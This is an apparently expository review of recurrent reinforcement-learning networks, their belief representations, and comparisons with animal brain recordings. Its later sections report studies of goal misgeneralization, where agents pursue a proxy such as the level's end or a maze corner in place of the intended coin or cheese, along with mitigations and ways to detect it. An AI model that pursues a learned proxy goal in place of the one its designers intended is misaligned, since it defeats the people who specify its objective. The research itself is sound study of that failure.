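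They then started each network at its fixed point, presented one odour, and counted the steps until its activity returned there. They called this count the odour memory, and measured the reward memory in the same way. In the second task, an ideal observer's beliefs return to their starting point about 15 steps after an odour, when reward is no longer possible, and about 10 steps after a reward, which is the minimum wait before the next odour. The odour memory was longer than the reward memory in every trained network. It was also longer in every network trained on the first task than in any network trained on the second, as one would expect if only the second task trained networks to stop waiting for a reward.

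The best random networks took around 200 steps to settle after either event, and their two memories were equally long on average.

| Network | Value estimate | Linear readout of beliefs | Longer memory for odour than for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 50 units | Accurate | 0.67 of variance | Yes |
| Trained, 2 units | Accurate | Much poorer | Yes |
| Random, standard starting weights, 50 units | Less accurate | 0.41 of variance | No |
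| Random, well-chosen connection strength, 50 units | Nearly as accurate as trained | Good | No |

The memory test identifies networks that training has adapted to the task. It is weaker evidence that they compute beliefs, because the two-unit networks also passed it. The test measures only how long two events affect a network's activity, and a network could have the right durations while losing many of the distinctions in the belief state.

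### Large and small rewards in hidden blocks

Hennig and colleagues repeated the study on a task by Babayan and colleagues, in which each block of five trials gave either 1 or 10 microlitres of liquid per trial. No cue identified the block, so the mouse had to infer it from the rewards. The value networks again produced almost the same errors as the Belief model, even when tested with intermediate amounts absent from their original training. A linear probe could also recover the beliefs. This is less informative than in the odour tasks because the blocks differ only in reward size, so an accurate value estimate already reveals which block the network expects, as with the rich and poor blocks.

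Between trials, the network's activity settled in one place during small-reward blocks and in another during large-reward blocks, as if there were two fixed points. But when the researchers withheld all input for long enough, activity in the example they show drifted from the large-reward position to the small-reward one. An ideal observer would remember the block indefinitely, whereas the network had learned to keep the two apart for up to 65 steps, or 13 seconds, the longest wait in its training data. If the researchers had tested only ordinary waits, the memory would have looked permanent.

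### Agents that choose by value

The mice and networks in these tasks could not influence what happened, but Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied agents that could, in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. Their recurrent networks estimated $Q$, the value of each possible action, and the agents usually took the action with the highest estimate.

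They estimated mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, instead of fitting a linear probe. This measure can detect a belief that the network stores in a form a linear probe would miss. In the maze where the agent sees the treasure's position only at the start, a 50-step corridor gives 102 equally common states to distinguish, so the network's activity can reveal at most $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

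To turn the correct way at the end, the agent has to remember only one bit, the side the treasure is on. The other five or so bits concern its own position. Position affects the value estimate because, with a discount factor of 0.98, a treasure worth 4 units at the end is worth only about 1.5 from fifty steps away. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating $Q$ generally requires more information about the past than acting optimally does. An agent that learned without estimating values might have kept much less information.

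In all the environments, information about the belief rose during training, as did the agents' reward. In a second environment, the agent walked on a mountain and sensed only its approximate altitude. Linear correlations between information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, and rank correlations, which compare only the order of the results, ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. But because both quantities rise during training, the correlations do not show that better beliefs caused better performance.

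In the runs with irrelevant random walks, information about the relevant variables rose over training while information about the random walks fell, so the networks were not just getting better at retaining everything. Both trends continued long after the agents had mastered the task. With four random walks, the trained network still carried more information about them than about the maze, because there was far more to know about them, so a single measurement after training would have made the irrelevant variables look more important.

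### Beliefs about which task it is

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can quickly learn new ones from the same family. In one common design, its connection weights stay fixed after training, and any further learning happens in its recurrent activity. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that this activity is a belief about which task the agent faces. The agent's apparent learning would then be inference about a hidden task state.

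The experiment compared two agents. The first carried its activity over from one attempt to the next. The second had its memory wiped between attempts but was told which task it was in from the second attempt onward. If the first agent's memory works as a belief about the task, the two should behave alike.

Both agents succeeded in two very simple environments. In one, they had ten attempts to choose between two arms, only one of which ever gave a reward. They guessed on the first attempt and then always chose the correct arm, which earns 9.5 rewards on average. In the other, they searched a corridor for a goal at one end and went straight to it on the next attempt.

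Alver and Precup consider the hypothesis confirmed, but their evidence is entirely behavioural, and in both environments a single attempt removes the uncertainty. An agent that remembers which arm gave a reward would therefore behave the same way as one that holds a probability. Noisier tasks would distinguish the two. Lambrechts and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a 2020 study by Mikulik and colleagues, which mapped the activity of such agents onto the information an optimal agent would keep, and back, with little error.

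The hypothesis explains some known failures. Agents of this kind perform poorly when rewards are rare, as expected if reward is their main evidence about the task. An agent that had learned to make a simulated ant robot walk forwards could not make it walk backwards. Under this hypothesis, it failed because it had never learned to recognise walking backwards as a possibility.

### A learning rule the brain could use

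Hennig and colleagues trained the value network by backpropagation through time, which traces an error back through earlier steps to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Neurons are unlikely to learn this way. They would have to process events in reverse order, and changes to each connection in the cortex would have to depend on the strength of connections further along, in the striatum, where the value estimate is thought to arise.

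Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, replaced it with a rule that looks back only one step. The connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ changes by an amount proportional to

$$\delta_t \; c_i \; g(x_i)\; x_j$$

where $x_j$ and $x_i$ are the activities of the sending and receiving units, $g$ is a fixed function, and $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error, which dopamine could broadcast. The exact rule would have $w_i$, the weight of unit $i$ in the value estimate, in place of $c_i$. Tsurumi and colleagues used fixed random numbers instead.

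Random feedback works because the network adapts to it. A positive error moves $w$ toward the current pattern of activity and changes the recurrent connections so that future activity moves toward $c$. Over many trials, $w$ therefore turns toward $c$, and the random feedback comes to adjust the recurrent connections in roughly the right direction. When the researchers allowed only positive weights, activity and feedback, which is more realistic for these brain connections, $w$ and $c$ pointed in broadly similar directions from the start, and learning generally improved.

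When a reward came three steps after a cue, the random-feedback networks estimated value about as well as networks that used the true weights. They also learned simplified versions of the odour tasks, in which rewards came after two or four steps and the second task omitted the reward on 40 percent of trials. Their errors reproduced both dopamine patterns, although the effect in the first task was small. Accuracy fell as the delay between cue and reward grew. Tsurumi and colleagues did not try to decode beliefs from the networks' activity, so the study doesn't show whether these networks encode beliefs as the original value network does.

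Tsurumi and colleagues found that their untrained networks did much worse than their trained ones, unlike the best random networks of Hennig and colleagues. Tsurumi and colleagues' networks had at most 40 units, which were simpler and had no gates. Their trials also ran together without a break, so leftover activity made the same cue produce a different pattern each time. Random networks can evidently hold enough information for some tasks, but how much they hold depends on their size, design and starting weights, so each study needs its own untrained baseline.

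The researchers also added an actor that chose between two options. Networks with random feedback learned to prefer a reward of 2 over a reward of 1, and mostly learned to wait one extra step for the larger reward, if they had enough units.

### From prediction to action

Hennig and colleagues point out that their tasks are a special case in which actions have no effect, so the true value is a weighted sum of the beliefs. In most environments, value also depends on what the agent will do next, and an agent that visits only a few states may never learn to infer the others.

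Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, trained ten actor-critic networks to decide when to act from a stream of "go" and "no-go" signals. Each trial begins in an unsafe state and becomes safe at an unpredictable moment, and the agent earns a reward only by acting in the safe state. The safe state always produces "go", but the unsafe state also produces it with probability $\theta$, which changes between blocks without notice. If the state becomes safe with probability 0.1 per step, three "go" signals in a row make it 87 percent likely to be safe when $\theta$ is 0.3, but only 45 percent when $\theta$ is 0.7. The agent therefore has to infer both the state and how reliable the signals are.

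The networks earned nearly as much as an ideal Bayesian agent and more than a simple alternative that kept a running average of "go" signals. The researchers then used the signals each network had received to calculate how far an ideal observer's belief in safety was above or below the threshold for acting. This distance accounted for 82 percent of the variance in the actor's output throughout the trials, even though a network could time its actions well without following the belief this closely between actions. The networks' activity also varied along a separate direction that tracked $\theta$.

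This is better evidence about behaviour than decoding from a shared layer, because the actor's output determines what the agent does. Similarly, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports that, when mice chose between two options whose hidden state switched at random, models with Bayesian beliefs best accounted for both their choices and their dopamine release. The value network is a reason for caution here too, since a learned network might fit these data equally well without calculating beliefs explicitly.

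In other acting agents, the value estimate depends on hidden facts about the agent itself. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) describes simulated foragers whose inputs did not include how full they were. Those with recurrent memory could estimate their fullness, and fullness helped to predict their value estimates, though it explained only a moderate share of the variance.

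However, an agent can perform well in training without forming a good belief. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained agents to steer to a target that vanished after 0.3 seconds. An agent could estimate its own movement from its last command or from what it saw, and in training the visual estimate had half as much noise. The best estimate of its velocity therefore weights vision at 80 percent and the command at 20 percent.

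The researchers compared actors and critics built as a single recurrent network with modular ones, in which a recurrent part passed its summary of the past to a separate part without memory. All the agents learned to stop close to the target. The researchers then tested them with different combinations of extra noise in their two sources of information, one of which was vision. The fully modular agents relied more on vision, which was the more reliable source, while agents whose critic was a single network relied more on the other source.

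These differences affected behaviour in new conditions. When the same joystick command moved the agent 1.5 or 2 times as fast as in training, modular agents adapted best, and a linear probe could read their position most accurately from the actor's activity. Agents with less accurate internal estimates of their position missed the target by more. Much of the difference between agents came from the design of the critic, which affected how the actor was trained.

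A representation that predicts value well may still be a poor guide for action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compares two ways of encoding a goal for a simulated robot, one learned by predicting value and one learned together with the actor. The value-based encoding was worse for choosing actions even though the value estimates were reliable. In language-model agents, *Represented but Not Used* (2026) finds that a linear probe can read action values from the network but that these values do not determine which action the agent takes.

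Giving agents the belief directly is not always enough either. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), agents received compact summaries of a belief and had to reach the correct one of five beacons. In two of the tasks, more detailed summaries did not consistently improve success, which stayed near the 20 percent expected from guessing and reached 26 percent with the best version.

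## Direct comparisons of trained networks with brains

Schwarcz and colleagues judged their networks against an ideal Bayesian observer, and Hennig and colleagues compared theirs with dopamine responses. A more direct test is to give a network and an animal the same task and compare the network's activity with recordings from the animal's brain. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers have to compare whole populations of units and neurons.

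### Measuring a match

A probe predicts a task variable from activity, whereas an encoding model predicts brain activity from network activity. The researcher feeds the network the same inputs that the subject received, records its activations $h_k(t)$, and predicts the reading of one voxel as a weighted sum:

$$\hat y(t) = \sum_k \beta_k\, h_k(t-d)$$

The delay $d$ allows for the slow blood response. With hundreds of activations, the weights could fit noise, so the researcher chooses them to minimise

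$$\sum_t \bigl(y(t)-\hat y(t)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \beta_k^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual readings on data held back from the fitting. Like a probe, an encoding model needs a baseline, since the raw pixels of a game would also predict activity in visual areas.

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without fitting any weights. The researcher measures how much activity differs between every pair of moments in the brain, does the same in the network, and correlates the two lists of differences. These differences depend on what each system represents. Suppose a driving game shows a car on the left by day, a car on the left at night, and a car on the right by day. The two daytime scenes have the most similar pixels, but a system that represents only the positions of cars would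 respond most similarly to the two scenes with a car on the left. The result of the analysis does not depend on how many units each system has or on what any single unit does.

Many animal studies make a looser comparison. They run the same analysis separately on the network and on the neurons, then check whether the results agree.

### Matches in the parietal cortex

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played the Atari games Pong, Enduro (a driving game) and Space Invaders. They trained a deep Q-network on each game. Each network takes in the last four frames, passes them through four hidden layers and outputs a value for each action. The networks learned without human data, and the researchers then fed them the frames the players had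 seen.

A linear decoder used the hidden layers to predict which way the player moved. Its accuracy was 84 percent in Enduro, 75 percent in Pong and 68 percent in Space Invaders, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the encoding analysis, the layers predicted activity in motor areas, the parietal cortex and the dorsal visual pathway, which runs from the visual cortex to the posterior parietal cortex.

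The baselines included a compressed version of the pixels, a deep Q-network trained on a different game, and a network trained to reconstruct the images without reward. The Q-network trained on the game participants played predicted brain activity better than all of these baselines, except in one participant. Since the network trained only on images did worse, learning to link images to reward and action must have improved the predictions.

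A Pong player needs to know the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity. Cross and colleagues found that the similarity structure of these features correlated at only 0.06 with that of the pixels, but at 0.53 and 0.55 with those of the network's last two hidden layers. It also correlated significantly with activity in visual, parietal and motor areas. In Enduro, the sky changes with the weather and the time of day, but this doesn't affect how players steer. Parietal areas preferred features that were insensitive to these changes more than early visual areas did, although most of the network's features still carried some information about the changes.

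One feature in the Enduro network detected the score display, which changes when the player earns a reward but does not cause the reward. This feature was among the worst predictors of brain activity in five of the six players. However, Cross and colleagues had pasted the same scoreboard into every frame before running the network, which weakens this evidence because the feature had little to respond to. They did this because the network predicted no reward whenever flags appeared on the scoreboard, which made its value estimates useless for those stretches of play.

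In their 2024 review, Moneta and colleagues report that Cross and colleagues found no link between the network's late layers and activity in the OFC and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but the study did not specifically test for one. Cross and colleagues fitted voxels across the whole brain, but they did not analyse the OFC separately and report no result for it. The OFC is also hard to scan. Four frames of Pong reveal the position and speed of everything on the screen, so the game leaves little hidden task state for the OFC to supply.

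Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, also found the best match to their agents in the posterior parietal cortex. Nine mice used a joystick to steer an object into a reward zone at the centre of a small arena. The researchers trained actor-critic agents on a simulated version of the task, tried 1,620 combinations of network design and training settings, and used the design that performed best. They imaged six regions of the mouse cortex, but not the OFC.

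The only reward came at the end of a trial, so the value of a position was $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T-t}]$, where $T-t$ is the time left until the object arrives. The researchers counted a neuron as representing value if its firing map across the arena resembled the value map. Of the neurons tuned to the object's position, 22.9 percent met this criterion, compared with 17.9 percent expected by chance. Of the neurons tuned to both position and movement, 17.4 percent matched the mouse's policy, compared with 5.6 percent expected by chance. Value and policy neurons both became more common with training in the agents and in parts of the mouse cortex.

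Value in this task is almost the same as closeness to the centre. To separate the two, Suhaimi and colleagues gave ten times as much water in one half of the reward zone as in the other, and neural tuning shifted toward the richer side in both mice and agents. When they disconnected the joystick and let the object move by itself, almost all policy units disappeared in the agents and policy neurons became much rarer in the mice. Silencing the parietal cortex cut the mice's success rate to 77 percent of normal, while silencing two other regions had no significant effect. Silencing value or policy units also impaired the agents.

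The same study looked for subgoals. Each mouse tended to steer the object to a particular corner before bringing it to the centre, and more neurons than expected were tuned to the part of the arena with that corner. Agents showed similar tuning after the researchers gave them an extra reward for reaching such a place. Suhaimi and colleagues suggest that the mice had attached an internal reward to the corner, though they allow that the neural activity may reflect something else. The joystick also moved more easily along one diagonal, so the corner may have been a convenient place to pass through. The extra neurons are a target signal at most, because nobody altered their activity to see whether the mouse would head somewhere else.

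### Matches in the orbitofrontal cortex

Moneta and colleagues argue that the late layers of reward-trained networks, those closest to the output, are a useful model of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). Training adjusts these layers only to improve value estimates or actions, yet they encode much more than value. In one Atari network, the last layer grouped frames partly by value and partly by how they looked or what strategy they called for. The late layers of AlphaZero, a chess program, encoded information such as whether the player was in check. In a network trained on a spatial task, only 10 to 50 percent of units were selective for value. The OFC also mixes value with task states, and Moneta and colleagues propose that the networks and the OFC both do this because predicting outcomes requires both kinds of information.

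The argument explains why a region that supports value computation might also encode many other variables. It explains less well why the OFC in particular would do so, because mixed selectivity is common elsewhere too. In the regions that Suhaimi and colleagues imaged, 74 percent of the task-related neurons showed it. Moneta and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have directly compared late network layers with OFC activity and that the available evidence is inconclusive.

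Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, compared trained networks with mouse brains, though without matching particular layers to the brain. Mice chose between two water spouts. On each trial, one spout received a drop with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1 (or 0.525 and 0.175), and the probabilities switched without warning every 60 to 80 trials. The researchers trained recurrent actor-critic networks on the same task. They changed the networks' weights only between sessions of 500 trials, so any learning within a session had to occur through changes in the networks' activity.

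They then tested whether the OFC, like the network, learns the task by changing its connections and then uses past rewards through its activity. In five mice, they used light after every choice to block the strengthening of connections between OFC neurons. Over 30 sessions, these mice were slower than five controls to learn to use past rewards. The same treatment had no detectable effect on mice that were already experts. But silencing OFC activity in experts before a choice largely removed the influence of past rewards on that choice, and the mice fell back on a habitual preference for one side. Silencing 30 percent of the network's units before a choice also reduced the influence of past rewards and increased the network's bias.

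These results conflict with those of Miller and colleagues, whose rats chose normally when the OFC was silenced at the moment of choice. Hattori and colleagues found an effect in mice even when they silenced the OFC only between trials or only during the roughly two seconds before the choice. The tasks differ in that the mice, unlike the rats, learned about the same options they chose between.

Hattori and colleagues could decode values from activity in both the networks and the OFC. Values and neural activity both drift slowly over a session and can correlate by accident, so they predicted the change in value between neighbouring trials from the change in activity. In the networks, the signal for the difference in value between the two sides grew during training and tracked how much past rewards influenced choice. In the OFC, that signal neither grew nor tracked this influence, but the signals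 for total value and for the value of the last choice did both.

A drop stayed in its spout until collected, so a spout became more likely to hold one the longer it went unvisited. After nine chances to fill, the poorer spout held a drop with probability $1 - 0.9^9 = 0.61$, slightly more than the 0.6 for a better spout that the mouse had just emptied. The networks also learned to exploit this by alternating between the spouts, while the mice mostly favoured the better one.

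*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward-trained network more closely with OFC recordings. Its recurrent agent can accept a small penalty to sample noisy information about one option before it chooses. A linear probe of the agent's activity could almost perfectly recover the ideal observer's estimate of each option's value and the certainty of that estimate.

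In earlier recordings from macaques choosing between two pictures, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex alternated between representing the value of one option and the value of the other. The agent's activity did the same. In both, the value of the option eventually chosen appeared more often, and activity alternated more before errors and when the rejected option was worth more. Some of this resemblance comes from the agent's design, because it receives information about only one option at a time. The researchers also adjusted the training settings for each experiment, partly to match the noise in the behaviour or recordings.

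Chen and colleagues found a less expected resemblance between the agent and a second set of macaque recordings. When information about the second picture arrived, the signal for the first picture's value rotated to a new direction in the space of OFC activity, and the signal for the second picture's value appeared close to the first's previous direction. The agent's activity did the same, although the task doesn't require it. An untrained network with the same inputs would be a useful baseline, since recurrent connections may rotate old information even without training.

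### A match with dopamine

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) applied the value network of Hennig and colleagues to a new problem. Mice learned that an odour, A, led to water 75 percent of the time. The researchers then added water on previously blank trials. One group received this water without warning, and another received it after a different odour, C.

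To measure how informative odour A is, researchers commonly subtract the probability of water without it from the probability with it. This difference fell from 0.75 to $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$ for both groups, but only the mice that received unannounced water licked less in response to odour A. Their dopamine response to it also fell sharply, while the other group's fell less.

The temporal-difference error explains the difference. When the odour appears, the error is $\gamma \hat V(\text{after}) - \hat V(\text{before})$. Unannounced water can arrive at any moment, which raises the value of the time before the odour and shrinks the error. Announced water comes only after another odour and a delay, so discounting makes it add less to that value. The model therefore needs a state for the time between trials. The researchers' best version has two hidden states, one in which the next trial is not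 yet due and one in which it is imminent, and its belief shifts gradually from the first to the second.

Value networks that received only the odours and rewards reproduced the dopamine results. In every network that reproduced the reduced response to odour A, a linear readout explained at least 57 percent of the variance in the belief that the next trial was not yet due. As in the earlier odour tasks, matching the dopamine responses does not show how the brain represents the task, because a simpler model with one unchanging state between trials gave the same pattern of responses to odour A, provided it discounted later rewards more steeply than earlier studies suggest. Qian and colleagues preferred the belief model partly because mice in the group with unannounced water stopped licking after an odour that meant no water and then gradually resumed, as if they increasingly expected the next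 trial.

### The same code from different algorithms

A code consists of the variables that activity carries and the form in which it carries them, while an algorithm is the series of steps that produces them. Suppose that two networks performing the task with rich and poor blocks both hold the number of payments minus failures, $d$, in the layer that a researcher records. The belief in "rich" is then $4^d/(1+4^d)$ in both. One network adds or subtracts one after each trial, while the other stores all the outcomes in a different layer and recounts them every time. An encoding model or similarity analysis would show a perfect match between the recorded layers, even though the two networks use different algorithms.

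Setting the recorded activity to zero would distinguish the two networks. Suppose the researcher does this after three payments, and the fourth trial also pays. The first network then has a count of 1 and a belief of 0.8, while the second recounts all four payments and has a belief of 0.996.

The mice in the spout task looked more like the second network. After a trial with the OFC silenced, the influence of past rewards largely returned on the following trials. If the OFC's ongoing activity had been the only record of those rewards, silencing it should have erased that record. Some record probably survived in other regions, or in OFC activity that the light failed to suppress. Hattori and colleagues also think other regions help maintain values, and they note that the brain is unlikely to adjust its connections by the method used to train the networks.

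Hennig and colleagues' random networks suggested that a brain-like code may not require trained recurrent connections. *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) similarly models the OFC as a "reservoir" whose varied activity already carries task states, and uses reward to train a linear readout.

Comparisons with brains can still rule out some candidates. Nekorkin and Maslennikov (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, find that networks trained by reward and networks trained on correct answers reach different internal solutions to the same tasks. Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, trained both kinds of network to move a simulated monkey arm, and only the reward-trained networks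 matched recordings from monkey motor cortex. This favours training by reward over training on correct answers, but other methods might match the recordings as well or better.

A network's activity can also closely match an animal's brain activity when the two have different goals. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes a virtual rat that Aldarondo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to imitate the recorded movements of real rats. Its network activity predicted activity in the real rats' motor cortex and striatum, and *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) reports that it did so better than alternative models. The virtual rat was rewarded for copying movements, whereas the real rats were moving around an open arena for their own reasons.

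## Testing agents where the training goal and its proxy come apart

A researcher can test which of two possible goals an agent pursues by putting it in levels where the goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues used this method in four games to produce the first published demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning.

They adapted the games from Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, and trained most agents on 100,000 levels. The agents were actor-critic networks without memory, and the actor and critic shared the layers that process the image.

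| Game | In training | Changed condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze, first variant | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Agent went to the corner |
| Maze, second variant | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line, both in random places | Agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102) |
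| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun and the first maze, a position predicted the reward as well as the object did. The agents kept their skills in the changed levels, where they still dodged enemies and found their way through unfamiliar mazes. (Other researchers later opened a network trained on a similar maze and edited its activity.)

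In the second maze, position did not indicate the goal, so the agent had to choose between a gem of the right colour and a red line of the right shape. The 89 percent figure excludes cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, and the training reward did not determine whether that was the goal.

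In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that picked up every key and opened the chests it came across did well. In the changed levels, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. It seemed to be pursuing keys, though not competently, since it sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

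### How often the goal and the proxy must separate

Langosco and colleagues also trained coin agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure. They also calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end hit it more often than that, so the coin may have had a slight effect on its path.

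The maze agent was harder to correct. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few corrective levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent's return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and following the proxy lowers that return only on a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly then falls short of the best possible return by at most 1 on those levels and by nothing on the rest, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end with this agent, though the theorem doesn't show that this is likely.

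Misgeneralization was common in their experiments. They built three small gridworlds modelled on the earlier games and varied $\alpha$, the share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy, from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced misgeneralizing agents until $\alpha$ reached about 10 percent, and the same was true in the keys and chests gridworld. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The 2 percent figure from CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

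Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret only when the cheese is elsewhere, so this method selects the informative levels without anyone having to name the proxy. All the regret-based methods they tried corrected the corner-seeking mouse when 1 percent of levels were informative. In keys and chests, however, one of them did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own experience. The approach also requires some informative levels to start from, or a way to create them, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

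### A definition based on trajectories

To claim that an agent competently pursues a goal, we need to distinguish pursuit from habit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this by describing a system either as a device, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which is described by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

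Langosco and colleagues build their definition on this comparison. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Its probability under the two descriptions is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $R$ runs over possible reward functions, $d$ runs over possible devices, and $\eta$ is the probability given to each in advance. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. The probability of any particular goal is then proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$.

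They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories they had constructed by rule. Some trajectories went straight to the place where the goal used to be. These had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description, so they were about eight million times more probable under the agent description. Others imitated a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. These had negative log probabilities of 72 and 69 respectively, and the probability that an agent produced them was only 0.07. The definition therefore distinguished a wrong goal from a lost skill in these clear, constructed cases.

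This calculation was feasible because the lists of possible goals and devices were short. A goal was one of at most 401 positions. A device reacted only to the kind of cell in front of it, so with four kinds of cell and four moves there were $4^4 = 256$ deterministic rules. In CoinRun, however, the reward might depend on the coin, the wall, the distance travelled or any other property of an image, and nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to all of these in advance. One could define $p(\tau \mid R)$ by training agents on $R$ and seeing what they do, but a single run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, and each candidate reward would need many runs.

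The choice of lists matters especially for the coin agent, because "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" could describe a goal or a device. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out another gap in the definition, calling it semi-formal because it doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

### What the critic predicted and what the actor did

An accurate critic must give a high value to the end of an ordinary CoinRun level, whatever feature it relies on. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counts for 0.90 of its full value and one 10 steps away for 0.99. An agent near the end also has fewer enemies left to pass. To find out what the critic relied on, the researchers had to vary the coin and the position separately.

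They compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic, like the actor, had learned a proxy.

The critic's proxy differed from the actor's. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it every time it got there (n = 114), so the actor's behaviour fits "move right". In the typical episode they show, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, where the coin lay in training. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from that peak would have named the wall and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there or turn back.

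This can happen because of how the critic trains the actor. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.85 of the full reward at one position and 0.90 a step further right. A step right then gives a temporal-difference error of $0.999 \times 0.90 - 0.85 = 0.049$, while standing still gives $0.999 \times 0.85 - 0.85 = -0.00085$. Training therefore makes moving right more likely there, and the same happens all along the level. The actor gets no information that the values lead up to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so neither the actor nor the critic was trained on what to do beyond that point.

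The actor's and critic's outputs beyond the wall are therefore both extrapolations, and the experiment doesn't show that the two disagreed anywhere in training. Nothing in the training levels would have revealed the difference. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could misgeneralize in this way even if the critic had learned the true values.

The two proxies also came from the same image-processing layers. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate networks in Procgen games. Compared with a shared network, the actor's layers carried 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in and 23 percent more about which action it had just taken. The critic's layers carried 35 percent more information about the level and 48 percent less about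 the action.

They illustrate the reason with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to distinguish good parts from defective ones. The critic needs information about how many parts are left, because that determines the reward still to come. The most compact summary that is sufficient for the critic doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action. The coin agent's shared layers had to support both the actor and the critic.

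In a small enough environment, a researcher can read the policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which have rules a person can inspect, unlike a network that plays CoinRun from images. It uses one tree to detect goal misgeneralization in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner. After further training with the goal and the hazards in varying places, the tree solved the randomised levels and was still readable.

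### Attribution maps on ordinary levels

Two years before the coin paper, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had examined a CoinRun agent in detail, and their results seemed to show a critic that valued coins. They used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations that produced it. If $a$ is the list of activations at one layer and $F$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the value estimate, then

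$$F(a) - F(0) = \sum_k a_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}(\alpha a)\; d\alpha$$

In effect, the researcher raises all the activations together from zero to their actual strength and records how much each one changes the value estimate as they rise. Each term in the sum is one activation's contribution, and a positive term means the activation raised the estimate.

Hilton and colleagues applied this to the third of five convolutional layers, the only one where they easily found interpretable features. They combined its channels into a handful of features and labelled each feature by the image patches that activated it most. One feature responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws and enemies. On ordinary levels, the coin feature usually had a positive share of the value.

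They warned that such shares can mislead, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. In their example, the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. A network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. It could also add nothing for the coin, which fits the later results with 950 images.

| Contribution of coin and wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
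|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
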